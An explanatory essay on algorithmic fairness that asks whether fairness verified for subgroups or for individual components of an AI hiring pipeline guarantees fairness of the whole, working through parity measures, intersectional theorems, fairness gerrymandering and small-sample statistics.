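# Bottom-up and top-down approaches to trustworthy AI: can fairness be checked part by part?

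## Parts, wholes and what counts as fair

Fairness in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how automated decisions treat people and the groups they belong to. Much of the research on it measures one trained program at a time, but the decisions that reach people usually result from several programs and human judgements in sequence. A bottom-up developer starts from the smallest parts and builds towards the whole, while a top-down developer starts from a requirement on the whole and either imposes it on the parts or divides it among them. The choice between these approaches raises a logical and partly mathematical question about whether checking the parts one at a time can establish that the whole is fair.

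Suppose an employer hires in four steps. An online platform shows the job advertisement to some of its users, a model scores the CVs and forwards the best, managers interview those applicants, and the managers then offer jobs to a few of them. The vendor of the CV model has a fairness certificate because an auditor ran the model on several thousand test CVs and found that it forwarded women's and men's at the same rate. A woman looking for work can't learn from this certificate whether the platform would have shown her the advertisement, how much weight the managers give the scores, or whether women who are interviewed get offers as often as men do. Even about the CV model, she learns only how it behaved on the test CVs.

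Engineers who verify ordinary software prove that a program M has a property P, written M ⊨ P. For a machine-learned model, Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data over which the claim is supposed to hold. One of her examples is a recruiting tool that decides whom to interview. Ideally the tool would be fair for any future population of applicants, but she leaves open how anyone could specify those populations in advance. In the hiring process above, a new advertisement changes D but not M, so the certificate may no longer apply even though the model is the same. It therefore matters whether an auditor tests a component in isolation on a reference population, or in place on the people who actually reach it.

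### Models, components and systems

Laws and standards often leave the boundary between "model" and "system" vague. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed definitions of both terms for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, and an architecture, which is the structure for computing with them. A system contains one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other pieces. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes a similar distinction in recital 97, where a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. More generally,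 a component is any piece of a system that people can build or test by itself, such as the CV model or the interview.

Who is held responsible can depend on where the line is drawn between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components outside the model had led it to produce the material.

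It is less clear whether people belong to the system. Sun and colleagues trace the difficulty to a 2019 report from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many AI rules have borrowed. In that report, an AI system has sensors, an operational logic, and actuators that act on the world. On a strict reading, a program that computes credit scores is not an AI system, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. But in the OECD's diagram, humans can serve as sensors and actuators, which makes credit scoring a hybrid of staff and software.

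For questions of fairness, it is hard to avoid a wide reading of "system" that includes every component that helps produce the outcome a person receives, including people and procedures. An applicant receives an offer or a rejection, not a score. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats fairness as a property of the broader process, which includes users, organisational procedures and accountability structures as well as the model and its interface. The textbook chapter *Fairness* reaches a similar position from the engineering side. To understand how a model's errors could hurt someone, it recommends finding out whether the software shows a prediction to a human reviewer or acts on it directly.

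### Measures of fairness, and trustworthy AI

Suppose 400 women and 600 men send in CVs, and 150 of the women and 300 of the men are qualified for the job. The model forwards the CVs of 120 women, 105 of them qualified, and 240 men, 210 of them qualified. Whether this is fair depends on the measure. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means a person gets the favourable outcome (here, the model forwards the CV), Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and A is the person's group.

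Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

The model fails demographic parity because it forwards 30% of the women and 40% of the men. This measure is easy to monitor because nobody needs to know which decisions were correct, but that is also its weakness. *Fairness* describes a bank that satisfies demographic parity even though it lends to the safest 20% of its white applicants and a random 20% of its Black applicants.

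The selection-rate ratio puts a size on the gap. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, define a group's success rate, SR, as the number of its members with the favourable outcome divided by the number of its members. They then divide the lowest rate by the highest:

SR_min / SR_max = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

A ratio of 1 means demographic parity. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, sets the minimum at 0.8, and the CV model's ratio is below that.

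Equal opportunity holds when qualified people receive the favourable outcome at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men)

Here the model passes, with 105 of 150 qualified women and 210 of 300 qualified men, 70% in both cases. Put the other way round, it wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified people in each group. (A stricter relative, equalized odds, also compares the unqualified. The model fails that one, since it forwards 6% of the unqualified women and 10% of the unqualified men.)

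So the same model, on the same applicants, is fair by equal opportunity and unfair by demographic parity. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. A model that made no mistakes would forward exactly the 150 qualified women and the 300 qualified men, which is 37.5% of the women and 50% of the men, so the ratio would again be 0.75. Someone who thinks fairness means judging everyone by the same relevant criteria will accept that result, but someone who thinks it means evening out unequal starting positions will not. Equal opportunity is also hard to apply in practice, because somebody has to decide who was qualified. The people who label the data may be biased, and an employer seldom finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

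Individual fairness does without groups. People who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. Wing credits the notion to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who stated it as a limit on how fast chances may change from one person to the next. For a yes-or-no decision it reads

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where p(x) is the probability that person x gets the favourable outcome and d(x, y) is a distance, fixed beforehand, that measures how much x and y differ in what matters for the job. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and the model forwards one with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.62, the gap of 0.08 is too large. Almost all the difficulty sits in d, since whoever sets it has already decided which differences between people count.

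None of these formulas measures what applicants think of the process. According to *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026), a fair system needs both formal verification across the whole pipeline and evidence that the people subject to its decisions consider those decisions fair.

Trustworthy AI means AI that meets several requirements, and fairness is one of them. The AI Act's *Recital 27* restates seven non-binding principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; transparency; accountability; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being; and, as a single principle, diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

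NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar list, and its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) warns that addressing the items individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness" because they trade off against each other. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects decisions about fairness. Apart from these trade-offs between requirements, a separate problem is whether a whole system meets a single requirement when each of its parts does. Fairness is a good requirement for studying this because it has formulas. Wing doubts that every item can have one. She notes that transparency and ethics may be hard to define formally, and verification can cover only what has been defined.

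### Two meanings of "part"

In debates about fairness, "parts" can mean subgroups of the people a system affects, such as women or Black women over 40, or components of the system itself, such as the CV model and the interview.

Sorting applicants by sex, race and age puts each one in exactly one of the smallest groups. The success rate of a larger group, such as all women, is therefore the average of the rates of the smaller groups inside it, weighted by their size. By contrast, the final result of a hiring process is not an average of its components' results, because the same applicant can pass through both the CV model and the interview, and each step changes who is left for the next.

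Calling a part fair also means something different when the parts are groups rather than components. A component can be fair or unfair by itself because it handles several groups, whose outcomes can be compared. A single group has only a success rate, and a rate of 30% can be unfair only in comparison with another group's rate, such as 40%. For groups, then, "every part is fair" has to mean that the smallest groups all have equal rates, and "the whole is fair" has to mean that the larger groups do.

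Filippi and colleagues move from one meaning to the other. Their mathematics concerns groups. It takes a set of people, each with some protected attributes and one outcome, and does not include components. But in their closing discussion, they conclude that nobody can enforce trustworthiness top-down or by "separating individual components from the larger system". They recommend a bottom-up, emergent and holistic approach. The whole has an emergent property because of how its parts are related, and no part has that property alone. On the holistic view, one can judge a part only in relation to the rest of the system.

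An approach can be both bottom-up and holistic, because "bottom-up" describes where the work starts and "holistic" describes a view about whether the parts can be judged separately. An employer could combine either starting point with either view on judging the parts, which gives four possible approaches.

| | Parts judged alone | Parts judged within the whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Start from the parts** | Buy a CV model and an interview scheme that each passed a separate fairness test, and put them together | Build the CV model first, then test and adjust it on the applicants whom the advertisement brings in and with the managers who use its scores |
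| **Start from the whole** | Set a target for job offers, give each step its own limit, and check each step against that limit only | Set a target for job offers, measure the offers, and trace any gap back through the steps |

An argument for starting with small parts is therefore not an argument against testing them separately, and a requirement that comes from the top may still let each team check its own component. Machine ethics, which studies how computers might reason about right and wrong, uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" in a different sense that doesn't concern how parts relate to wholes. Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that a top-down system in this field applies an ethical theory that its designers have programmed, while a bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from data.

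Fairness of every part is sufficient if it guarantees fairness of the whole, and necessary if the whole cannot be fair without it. Wing raises the question of sufficiency for components when she asks how verifying one of them "lifts" to the system, and which properties are local and which are global, where a global property is one that a piece-by-piece check would miss. Both sufficiency and necessity need separate answers for groups and for components. Filippi and colleagues prove that equal rates across all the smallest groups guarantee equal rates across the larger ones, but fair components can combine into an unfair system.

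The employer who buys only certified tools assumes that fair parts are sufficient for a fair whole. A critic who condemns the whole hiring process because its CV model favours men assumes that fair parts are necessary, and would first have to rule out that the interviewers offset the model's bias, on purpose or by accident.

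## Parts as groups of people: why fairness passes up from small groups but not down from large ones

An employer that records the sex and race of its applicants, with two values for each, can sort them into nine groups. Four are defined by both attributes (white men, Black men, white women and Black women), four by only one, such as women, and the ninth contains everyone. Filippi and colleagues start their case for bottom-up development from this structure, arranging the groups in levels. For each attribute, a group either has one of the two values or leaves the attribute open, so M attributes give 3^M groups. Level 0 consists of the 2^M smallest groups, or cells, which leave no attribute open. Each level above it leaves one more attribute open, and level M is the whole population. Three attributes give 27 groups, and ten give 59,049, of which 1,024 are cells.

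### Why gaps narrow as groups merge

Their theorem is that, from one level to the next, the lowest success rate never falls and the highest never rises. To see why, take any group above level 0, such as women, and split it by an attribute that it leaves open, such as race:

SR(women) = w × SR(Black women) + (1 − w) × SR(white women)

where w is the share of the women who are Black. A weighted average like this can't lie outside the numbers that go into it. Every group above the cells splits in the same way, so no group can do worse than the worst-off group one level down, or better than the best-off. As groups merge, the difference between the highest and lowest rates can only shrink or stay the same, and the ratio SR_min / SR_max can only rise or stay the same.

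The CV model that forwarded 30% of 400 women and 40% of 600 men might have treated the four cells like this:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 50 of 200 (25%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| **Men** | 70 of 200 (35%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| **All** | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

Selection rates differ by up to 17.5 percentage points among the cells (combinations of sex and race), but by only 10 points between the sexes and 10 between the races. The ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest is 0.59 among the cells and 0.75 when people are grouped by sex or race alone.

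If all the cells have the same rate, every average of them has that rate too, and in this sense fairness passes up. The theorem also covers rates that are only nearly equal. If an employer keeps the rates of all its cells within 5 points of each other, the rates of all larger groups will also be within 5 points of each other. This includes groups that do not appear in the levels, such as Black women and white men taken together, because any group that the recorded attributes can define is a collection of cells.

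Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, had already proved a similar result, which Filippi and colleagues credit. Their measure, differential fairness, compares the chances of each outcome in every pair of cells:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | cell i) / P(outcome | cell j) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means all cells have the same chances, and an ε of 0.223 lets the ratio fall as low as 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The limit applies to rejections as well as acceptances, so it is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Foulds and colleagues proved that leaving out attributes never increases ε, however many values each attribute has. They also computed ε on the Adult data, a set of 1994 US census records that fairness researchers often use, where the outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The last column below converts ε into the largest ratio between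 two groups' chances of the same outcome.

| Attributes that define the groups | ε | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality (US or not) | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| Race | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Sex | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Sex and nationality | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Race and nationality | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| Race and sex | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| Race, sex and nationality | 1.98 | 7.2 |

The theorem saves auditors work. With ten attributes, if the rates in the 1,024 cells are nearly equal, so are the rates in the other 58,025 groups. An auditor who still wants every rate can get them with less computation by using the procedure that Filippi and colleagues describe. It counts people and successes once for each cell, then adds those counts to get totals for the larger groups, instead of going through the whole dataset again for every group.

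The theorem doesn't make it easier to equalize the cells. Foulds and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult data with a penalty on ε, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. ε fell from 1.65 to 0.43 when measured on the probabilities the network assigned, but only from 2.12 to 1.60 when measured on its yes-or-no predictions. An ε of 1.60 still allows one cell about five times another's chance of some outcome.

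### Fairness gerrymandering

Equal rates in the large groups do not guarantee equal rates in the small ones. Suppose that each cell has 100 applicants and that the model forwards them at these rates:

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| **Women** | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| **All** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds no gap between men and women or between white and Black applicants. But Black women and white men are 40 points behind Black men and white women. An average of 50% can come from 50 and 50 or from 30 and 70, and an auditor can't tell which from the average alone.

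Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one side. In their example, the model accepts all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. They also found similar violations in models trained on real data with standard methods, so such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. The underlying concern dates back at least to the 1980s, when Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way racism and sexism together can harm Black women more than the sum of the two.

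Fairness by single attributes is still some evidence about the cells. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Molina and Loiseau derived high-probability bounds that show when equal treatment by single attributes is enough. So an auditor has to rule out the failure but need not expect it in every dataset.

Ruling it out can be hard. Kearns and colleagues call a model γ-fair if, for every group g in some large collection,

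(share of the population in g) × |success rate of g − overall success rate| ≤ γ

In the table above, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 20 percentage points below the overall rate, so their share times their gap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. An auditor with a short list of groups can do this calculation for each one, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

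Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. The task in that problem is to find a simple rule that predicts a label better than a coin toss, if one exists, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly. In an audit, the label is the model's decision and the rules are group memberships. When the overall success rate is 50% and some group violates the condition by γ, membership of that group predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 50% plus γ. Conversely, if membership of a group predicts the decisions that accurately, then either that group or everyone outside it violates the condition by at least γ/2. In the example, guessing by sex alone or by race alone is right half the time. Guessing that the model rejects Black women and forwards everyone else is right 60% of the time, and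 a learning algorithm would find the group through this higher accuracy.

Learning theorists had already shown that this kind of learning is hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as a list of attributes that a person must have. So, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no auditing algorithm can finish in polynomial time for some populations, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. An employer with four yes-or-no attributes has only 16 cells and can just count. The difficulty matters for auditors with dozens of attributes, or with continuous attributes such as income.

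Even then, ordinary methods may do well on real data. Kearns and colleagues tested theirs on records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes, most of them measures of racial make-up. The model predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. In each round, one algorithm searched for the group of communities whose false positive rate most violated the fairness requirement, and another adjusted the model in response. Most runs settled after about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from a 12% error rate with a violation of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no violation found. A model that always predicts low crime has a 30% error rate. The search algorithm relies on a rule of thumb, so it could have missed a violation.

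Foulds and colleagues object to the first factor in the formula, the share of the population, because it discounts small minorities. They imagine a model that accepts 80% of one group and 10% of another. If the second group is half the population, the formula gives 0.175, but if it is 1%, the formula gives about 0.007 with the same acceptance rates. Kearns and colleagues include the factor because nobody can estimate rates reliably in tiny groups.

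The upward theorem also fails with this factor, because merging two groups adds their shares. On data about COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Foulds and colleagues measured a violation of 0.060 for race and sex together but 0.066 for sex alone. So someone who uses this measure can't check only the cells and infer that the larger groups meet the same limit.

### Where the guarantee stops

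The theorem limits the gap between groups but doesn't determine which group is ahead. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a university whose figures they adapted from a medical study. Among applicants of one race, the university admits 93% of gender A and 87% of gender B. Among applicants of the other race, it admits 73% of A and 69% of B. A is ahead within each race, yet overall the university admits 78% of A and 83% of B. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because three quarters of the A applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rates, while about three quarters of the B applicants belong to the other. The gap still narrows as the theorem requires, from 24 points between the highest and lowest of the four combinations of race and gender to 5 points between the genders. But an auditor looking only at the totals would conclude that the university favours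 B.

It is also easy to misread the theorem as a guarantee about units such as departments. Suppose that one department admits 80% of its applicants and another 20%, and that each treats men and women exactly alike. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and everyone else applies to the second, the university admits

men: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 of 100

women: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 of 100

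Neither department has a gap, but the university has one of 36 points. This is consistent with the theorem, because the cells now combine sex with department and their rates are 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%, which allows any gap up to 60 points. The theorem guarantees equality between the larger groups only when all the cells share one rate, and departments that each have parity can still have different rates. The university would also have parity if men and women applied to the two departments in the same proportions.

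*Differential Fairness*, the journal version of Foulds and colleagues' paper, recounts a real case from the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate because they were more likely to apply to selective departments. Yet both versions of the paper contain a theorem that fairness inside every department guarantees the same degree of fairness for the whole university. The example with 68 men and 32 women refutes it, since ε is 0 in each department and 0.75 overall. The proof compares two sums, one for each sex, with a term for every department. Dividing every term by the same number would leave the ratio of the sums unchanged, but the proof divides each term by a rate that differs between departments. The theorem about leaving out attributes has a separate proof and is sound.

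The choice of attributes sets another limit, because the cells are only the smallest groups that the recorded attributes can define. If the employer adds age, its four cells become eight, and equal rates among the four don't guarantee equal rates among the eight, just as equal rates by sex didn't guarantee equal rates among the four. *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for software that analyses faces, splits people by visual context as well as demographic attributes, to find groups that a demographic audit would miss. The splitting has to stop somewhere, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people about whom it was mistaken.

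### Which measures pass up

The proof works for any measure that marks each person yes or no and averages the marks across the group. For equal opportunity, an auditor keeps only the qualified people and marks "yes" for those the model forwards. Each group's score is still a weighted average of its subgroups' scores, but the weights depend on how many qualified people each subgroup contains. Filippi and colleagues extend the theorem in the same way to false positive rates, precision and several other measures. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) credits Morina and colleagues with a similar extension of differential fairness in 2019.

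Accuracy belongs on the list too, but Filippi and colleagues define it incorrectly. They mark a decision as correct only if the true label and the predicted label are both 1 (a logical AND). This counts qualified people whom the model forwards but leaves out unqualified people whom it rightly rejects. Under this definition, the CV model is correct for 105 of 400 women (26%) and 210 of 600 men (35%). Counting everyone for whom the two labels agree gives 340 of the women (85%) and 480 of the men (80%). The mistake therefore makes the model appear more accurate for men when it is more accurate for women. The theorem still holds, because the corrected mark is still a yes or a no for each person.

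Individual fairness passes in the opposite direction because it sets a condition on every pair of people rather than on an average. If it holds in the whole population, it holds in every subgroup, but it can hold within each subgroup and fail in the whole population. For example, a model that forwards every woman with probability 0.3 and every man with probability 0.7 treats all women alike and all men alike, but a woman's chance is 0.4 lower than that of an equally suitable man.

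Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, consider a simpler version of individual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute leaves the output the same. They argue that a system can meet this requirement for each of two attributes separately and still fail it for the pair. In their example, among groups of people who share both attributes, the favourable rate is 90% in two groups of 100 and 75% in two groups of 240, which averages to 79% for either value of either attribute. The argument depends on descriptions of people that omit one of the attributes. If every description includes both, changing just one moves the rate from 90% to 75%, so the system fails the test for a single attribute. A system that passed every such test would also pass for the pair, because changing both attributes is the same as changing one and then the other.

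### Small groups and chance

The theorem is true of whatever rates an auditor puts into it, including rates that are partly luck. If a model forwards each person in a cell of n people with probability p, the cell's success rate has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 people in a cell and a selection probability of 0.5, the standard deviation of the cell's selection rate is 5 percentage points, so the rate will usually fall between 40% and 60%. Among 1,024 such cells, the lowest and highest rates are typically a little over three standard deviations from the middle, at about 34% and 66%. Their ratio is about 0.52, far below four fifths, even though the model gives everyone the same chance of selection.

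Filippi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on synthetic data, with ten attributes, 100 people in each cell and a true rate of 50% everywhere. The lowest and highest rates moved towards 50% from level to level, as expected from the theorem. This narrowing is mathematically certain with or without bias, so it isn't evidence of fairness. Their second measure, the variance of the cells' rates divided by the variance expected from chance alone, is more informative. This ratio was 0.98 for the fair data. It rose to 1.73 when they raised the probability of success by 0.1 in 100 cells and lowered it by 0.1 in 100 others, and to 13.34 with shifts of 0.4.

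Filippi and colleagues also applied the method to the Adult data, which cover 48,842 people. They used four attributes (sex, race, age and marital status) with two values each, which gave 16 cells, the smallest with 228 people. When they drew 100 people at a time from each cell, the rates narrowed more slowly than in the synthetic data and varied much more than chance would explain. The outcome was each person's income as the census recorded it, not a model's decision, so the test found inequality in American incomes and did not audit an AI system. It does show that the method can detect this kind of pattern. To limit race to two values and keep enough people in each cell, they put Black, Asian and Native American people into one group, which by their own theorem can hide gaps between those groups.

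Collecting more data would help, but some groups are small in the population itself. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat this as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. An auditor who skips groups with too little data will tend to skip the smallest minorities, but one who acts on every apparent gap will often be correcting differences that are due to chance.

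One statistical response is to smooth the rates by adding a constant α to the count of each outcome, as Foulds and colleagues do. Without smoothing, a cell of three people with no successes has an observed rate of 0, and ε becomes infinite. With α = 1, the rate becomes (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) objects that when many attributes leave many cells nearly empty, the choice of α determines the answer.

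More recent work treats an audit as a series of statistical tests. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones, where that test is unreliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis that includes this work, describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for any test to establish a gap of a given size. For example, in a group of 25 people with a true rate near 50%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 10 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Fixed thresholds such as four fifths don't account for this uncertainty. According to Ferrara, they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

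A test that only accepts or rejects doesn't measure how bad a gap is, so *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores the part of each gap that chance can't explain. It puts a confidence interval around the difference between a group and everyone else, and takes the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. If a group is 12 points behind and the interval runs from 3 to 21 points, the score is 3. If the interval includes zero, the score is 0. A score of 0 doesn't mean the model treats the group fairly, because in a small group even a large gap can have an interval that includes zero.

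The same paper uses a related calculation during training, so that any loss of accuracy comes mainly from closing gaps supported by evidence. It argues that earlier methods reduce accuracy needlessly by closing gaps that are only noise in the training data.

Testing the cells alone is still not enough, because a gap too small to detect in one cell can be clear in a larger group. Suppose again that there are 1,024 cells of 100 people, half of them cells of women, and that the model forwards women with probability 0.475 and men with probability 0.525. The 5-point difference is about one standard deviation for a single cell, so an auditor who tests each cell separately will find almost nothing beyond the usual false alarms. But the 51,200 women as a group are also about 5 points behind the 51,200 men, and for groups that large the difference is 16 times its standard error. Fairness passes up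 from cells whose true rates are equal, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that the rates are equal, so the larger groups need their own tests.

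## Does the result show that trustworthiness must emerge from below?

Filippi and colleagues use their theorem about groups to support a much wider conclusion about how to build trustworthy AI. Their argument, in a short section on "fractal fairness", runs roughly as follows:

1. Fairness passes up from small groups to large ones, and bias passes down from large groups to small ones.
2. So developers should think about fairness locally and from the bottom up.
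3. So nobody can consider the parts of a system in isolation from the whole.
4. So nobody can make an AI system trustworthy by imposing requirements from the top or by working on its components separately. Trustworthiness is "an emergent, fractal and relational property" of the whole system.

The opening claim is true, although its two halves state the same fact. If merging groups never widens the largest gap, then any gap between large groups implies a gap at least as wide between some of the cells. The CV model that forwards 30% of women and 40% of men must therefore have two cells whose forwarding rates differ by at least 10 points. But a bias against women overall doesn't have to appear as a bias against each group of women. In Simpson's paradox, a group can have a lower rate overall but a higher rate in every subgroup.

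The advice to start with the smallest groups is reasonable too, since equalizing the cells also equalizes the larger groups. But it doesn't follow that fairness has to be built up group by group. Foulds and colleagues trained the whole model with a penalty on ε, a single number calculated over all pairs of cells. Kearns and colleagues began with a requirement covering a large collection of groups and adjusted the model until it met that requirement. Both of these top-down methods reduced gaps between small groups.

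A purely bottom-up check also relies on the rates that are hardest to measure. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) train models to be fair to a chosen list of groups, large and small. When they left the single-attribute groups off the list, fairness between those groups sometimes got worse even though the cells scored well. For the smallest cells, training did not reliably improve results on new data.

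Kim and colleagues also give an example in which the cells seem fairer than the larger groups. Four cells of equal size have success rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each cell's rate differs from the overall rate of 50% by 0.4, and multiplying that gap by the cell's share of the population gives a score of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Merging the cells in pairs gives one group at 90% and one at 10%, for which they report a disparity of 0.4. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the two scores come from different formulas. Under the cells' formula, the merged groups would score 0.2, and without the weights, the cells and the merged groups would all score 0.4.

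### From groups to components

The argument moves from groups to components by using the word "system" in two senses. Filippi and colleagues begin with "one complex system involving all possible intersectional groups", whose parts are groups such as women and Black women. By the end of the section, they are writing about an AI system, whose parts are components such as a CV model and an interview. The theorem doesn't cover components because it depends on averaging, and job offers are not an average of what the CV model and the interview do.

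The conclusion about components could still be true. Other researchers have proved, without relying on the theorem about groups, that fair components can combine into an unfair system.

Even for groups, the theorem is an odd basis for the claim that nobody can consider the parts in isolation from the whole. It means that checking the smallest parts is enough, which supports part-by-part checking.

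### A common target

The best reply is that an auditor can't check a cell by itself, because its rate is fair or unfair only compared with the rates of other groups. Parity is a relation between groups, so "relational" seems the right word for it.

A common target makes the comparison unnecessary. Suppose the employer decides that the CV model should forward 40% of every cell, give or take 2 points, and gives each cell's records to a different auditor. The auditor who has the records of Black women can pass or fail the model on that group without seeing any others. If every auditor passes it, no two cells are more than 4 points apart, and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is at least

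0.38 / 0.42 ≈ 0.90

The larger groups must also be between 38% and 42%, because their rates are averages of the cells' rates. More generally, a tolerance of τ around a target t keeps all gaps within 2τ, and it guarantees the four-fifths ratio if τ is at most t/9. For a target of 40%, this limit is about 4.4 points.

The employer has imposed parity from the top and verified it on separate parts, both of which the argument rules out. The comparison between groups took place earlier, when the employer chose one target for everyone, and that choice does depend on the whole. An employer with 1,000 applicants and time to interview 400 can set the target at 40%, but if it has time for only 300, the target has to fall to 30% even though no group's records have changed.

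One drawback of separate checks is that all the auditors will fail a model that forwards exactly 50% of every cell, even though it forwards every group at the same rate. Meeting the target is therefore sufficient for near-parity but not necessary. Separate checks also require a lot of data, since estimating a rate near 40% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,300 people in each cell.

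Himmelreich and colleagues propose a related test that sets a minimum instead of a target. They compare the model's accuracy for each group with a fixed level c, regardless of its accuracy for other groups. Their "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough and fails it only if the data show that some group is below c. Their "pessimist" presumes the opposite and passes the model only if the data show that every group is above c. Suppose c is 70% and the model is right for 75 of the 100 people in a group. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 82%. The optimist would pass the model on this group and the pessimist would not.

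This test rests on a different idea of fairness, in which everyone should have enough rather than the same. On this view, a group's rate can be unfair regardless of other groups' rates. Given enough data, a model that is right for 71% of one group and 99% of another would pass both versions. Whether fairness is relational therefore depends on which idea of fairness one accepts, and a theorem about averages can't determine that.

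### Requirements that don't behave like averages

The conclusion is about trustworthiness, which includes much more than fairness. Filippi and colleagues prove their result for success rates and several measures of error, and leave a full description of the measures their method covers to future work. Some of the requirements usually listed for trustworthy AI behave quite differently.

The holistic view is correct about privacy when the parts are figures that the employer publishes, because figures that are safe separately can reveal a person's result when combined. This reason is unrelated to weighted averages. For example, one figure might show that the CV model forwarded 120 of 400 women, and another that it forwarded 119 of the 399 women under 60. Each figure covers hundreds of people and reveals nobody's result, but anyone who subtracts one from the other learns that the model forwarded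 the only woman aged 60 or over.

Robustness can follow a different pattern. Suppose the requirement is that no applicant can change the model's decision just by reformatting a CV. A single exception violates it, so the whole population meets the requirement exactly when every group does. An auditor can therefore check each group without a comparison or a target. No single rule about parts and wholes covers parity, privacy and robustness, so a result about parity alone can't support a claim about all three.

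### What "emergent" could mean

Philosophers use "emergent" for at least two very different things. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) calls a property of the whole strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is unexpected but could be deduced with enough calculation. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad had already argued in 1925 that nobody could deduce an emergent property of the whole even from complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation or in other combinations.

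Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defines weak emergence more narrowly. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, but can be derived only by simulating them step by step. If there is a shortcut, the property is merely "resultant". His example of a resultant property is the shape of a circle. No single point has a shape, but we can deduce that the points form a circle if we know they are all the same distance from a centre.

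Parity between groups is resultant in the same way. No single group can have it, but an auditor can see whether the cells' rates are equal and can calculate the rate of every larger group from the sizes and rates of its cells. The theorem's proof is such a calculation, so it doesn't support strong emergence. It doesn't support Bedau's weak emergence either, because that requires that there be no short cut, and a weighted average is one. Parity is emergent only in the sense that no part has it alone. Chalmers considers this sense too common to be interesting, since filing cabinets and decks of cards have such properties. Such a property also doesn't have to arise from below, since someone who draws a circle with a compass imposes the shape from the start.

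Wimsatt (1997) describes a more generous standard in *Aggregativity*. He observes that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized, even when they can explain it from the parts. He contrasts such properties with aggregative ones, for which the whole is just the sum of its parts. Among other things, an aggregative property stays the same when someone divides the whole up differently. The number of people the model forwards is the same however an auditor sorts the applicants, but parity can change with the sorting. In the gerrymandering example, the gap is zero when the auditor sorts people by sex or by race, and 40 points when the auditor sorts them by both.

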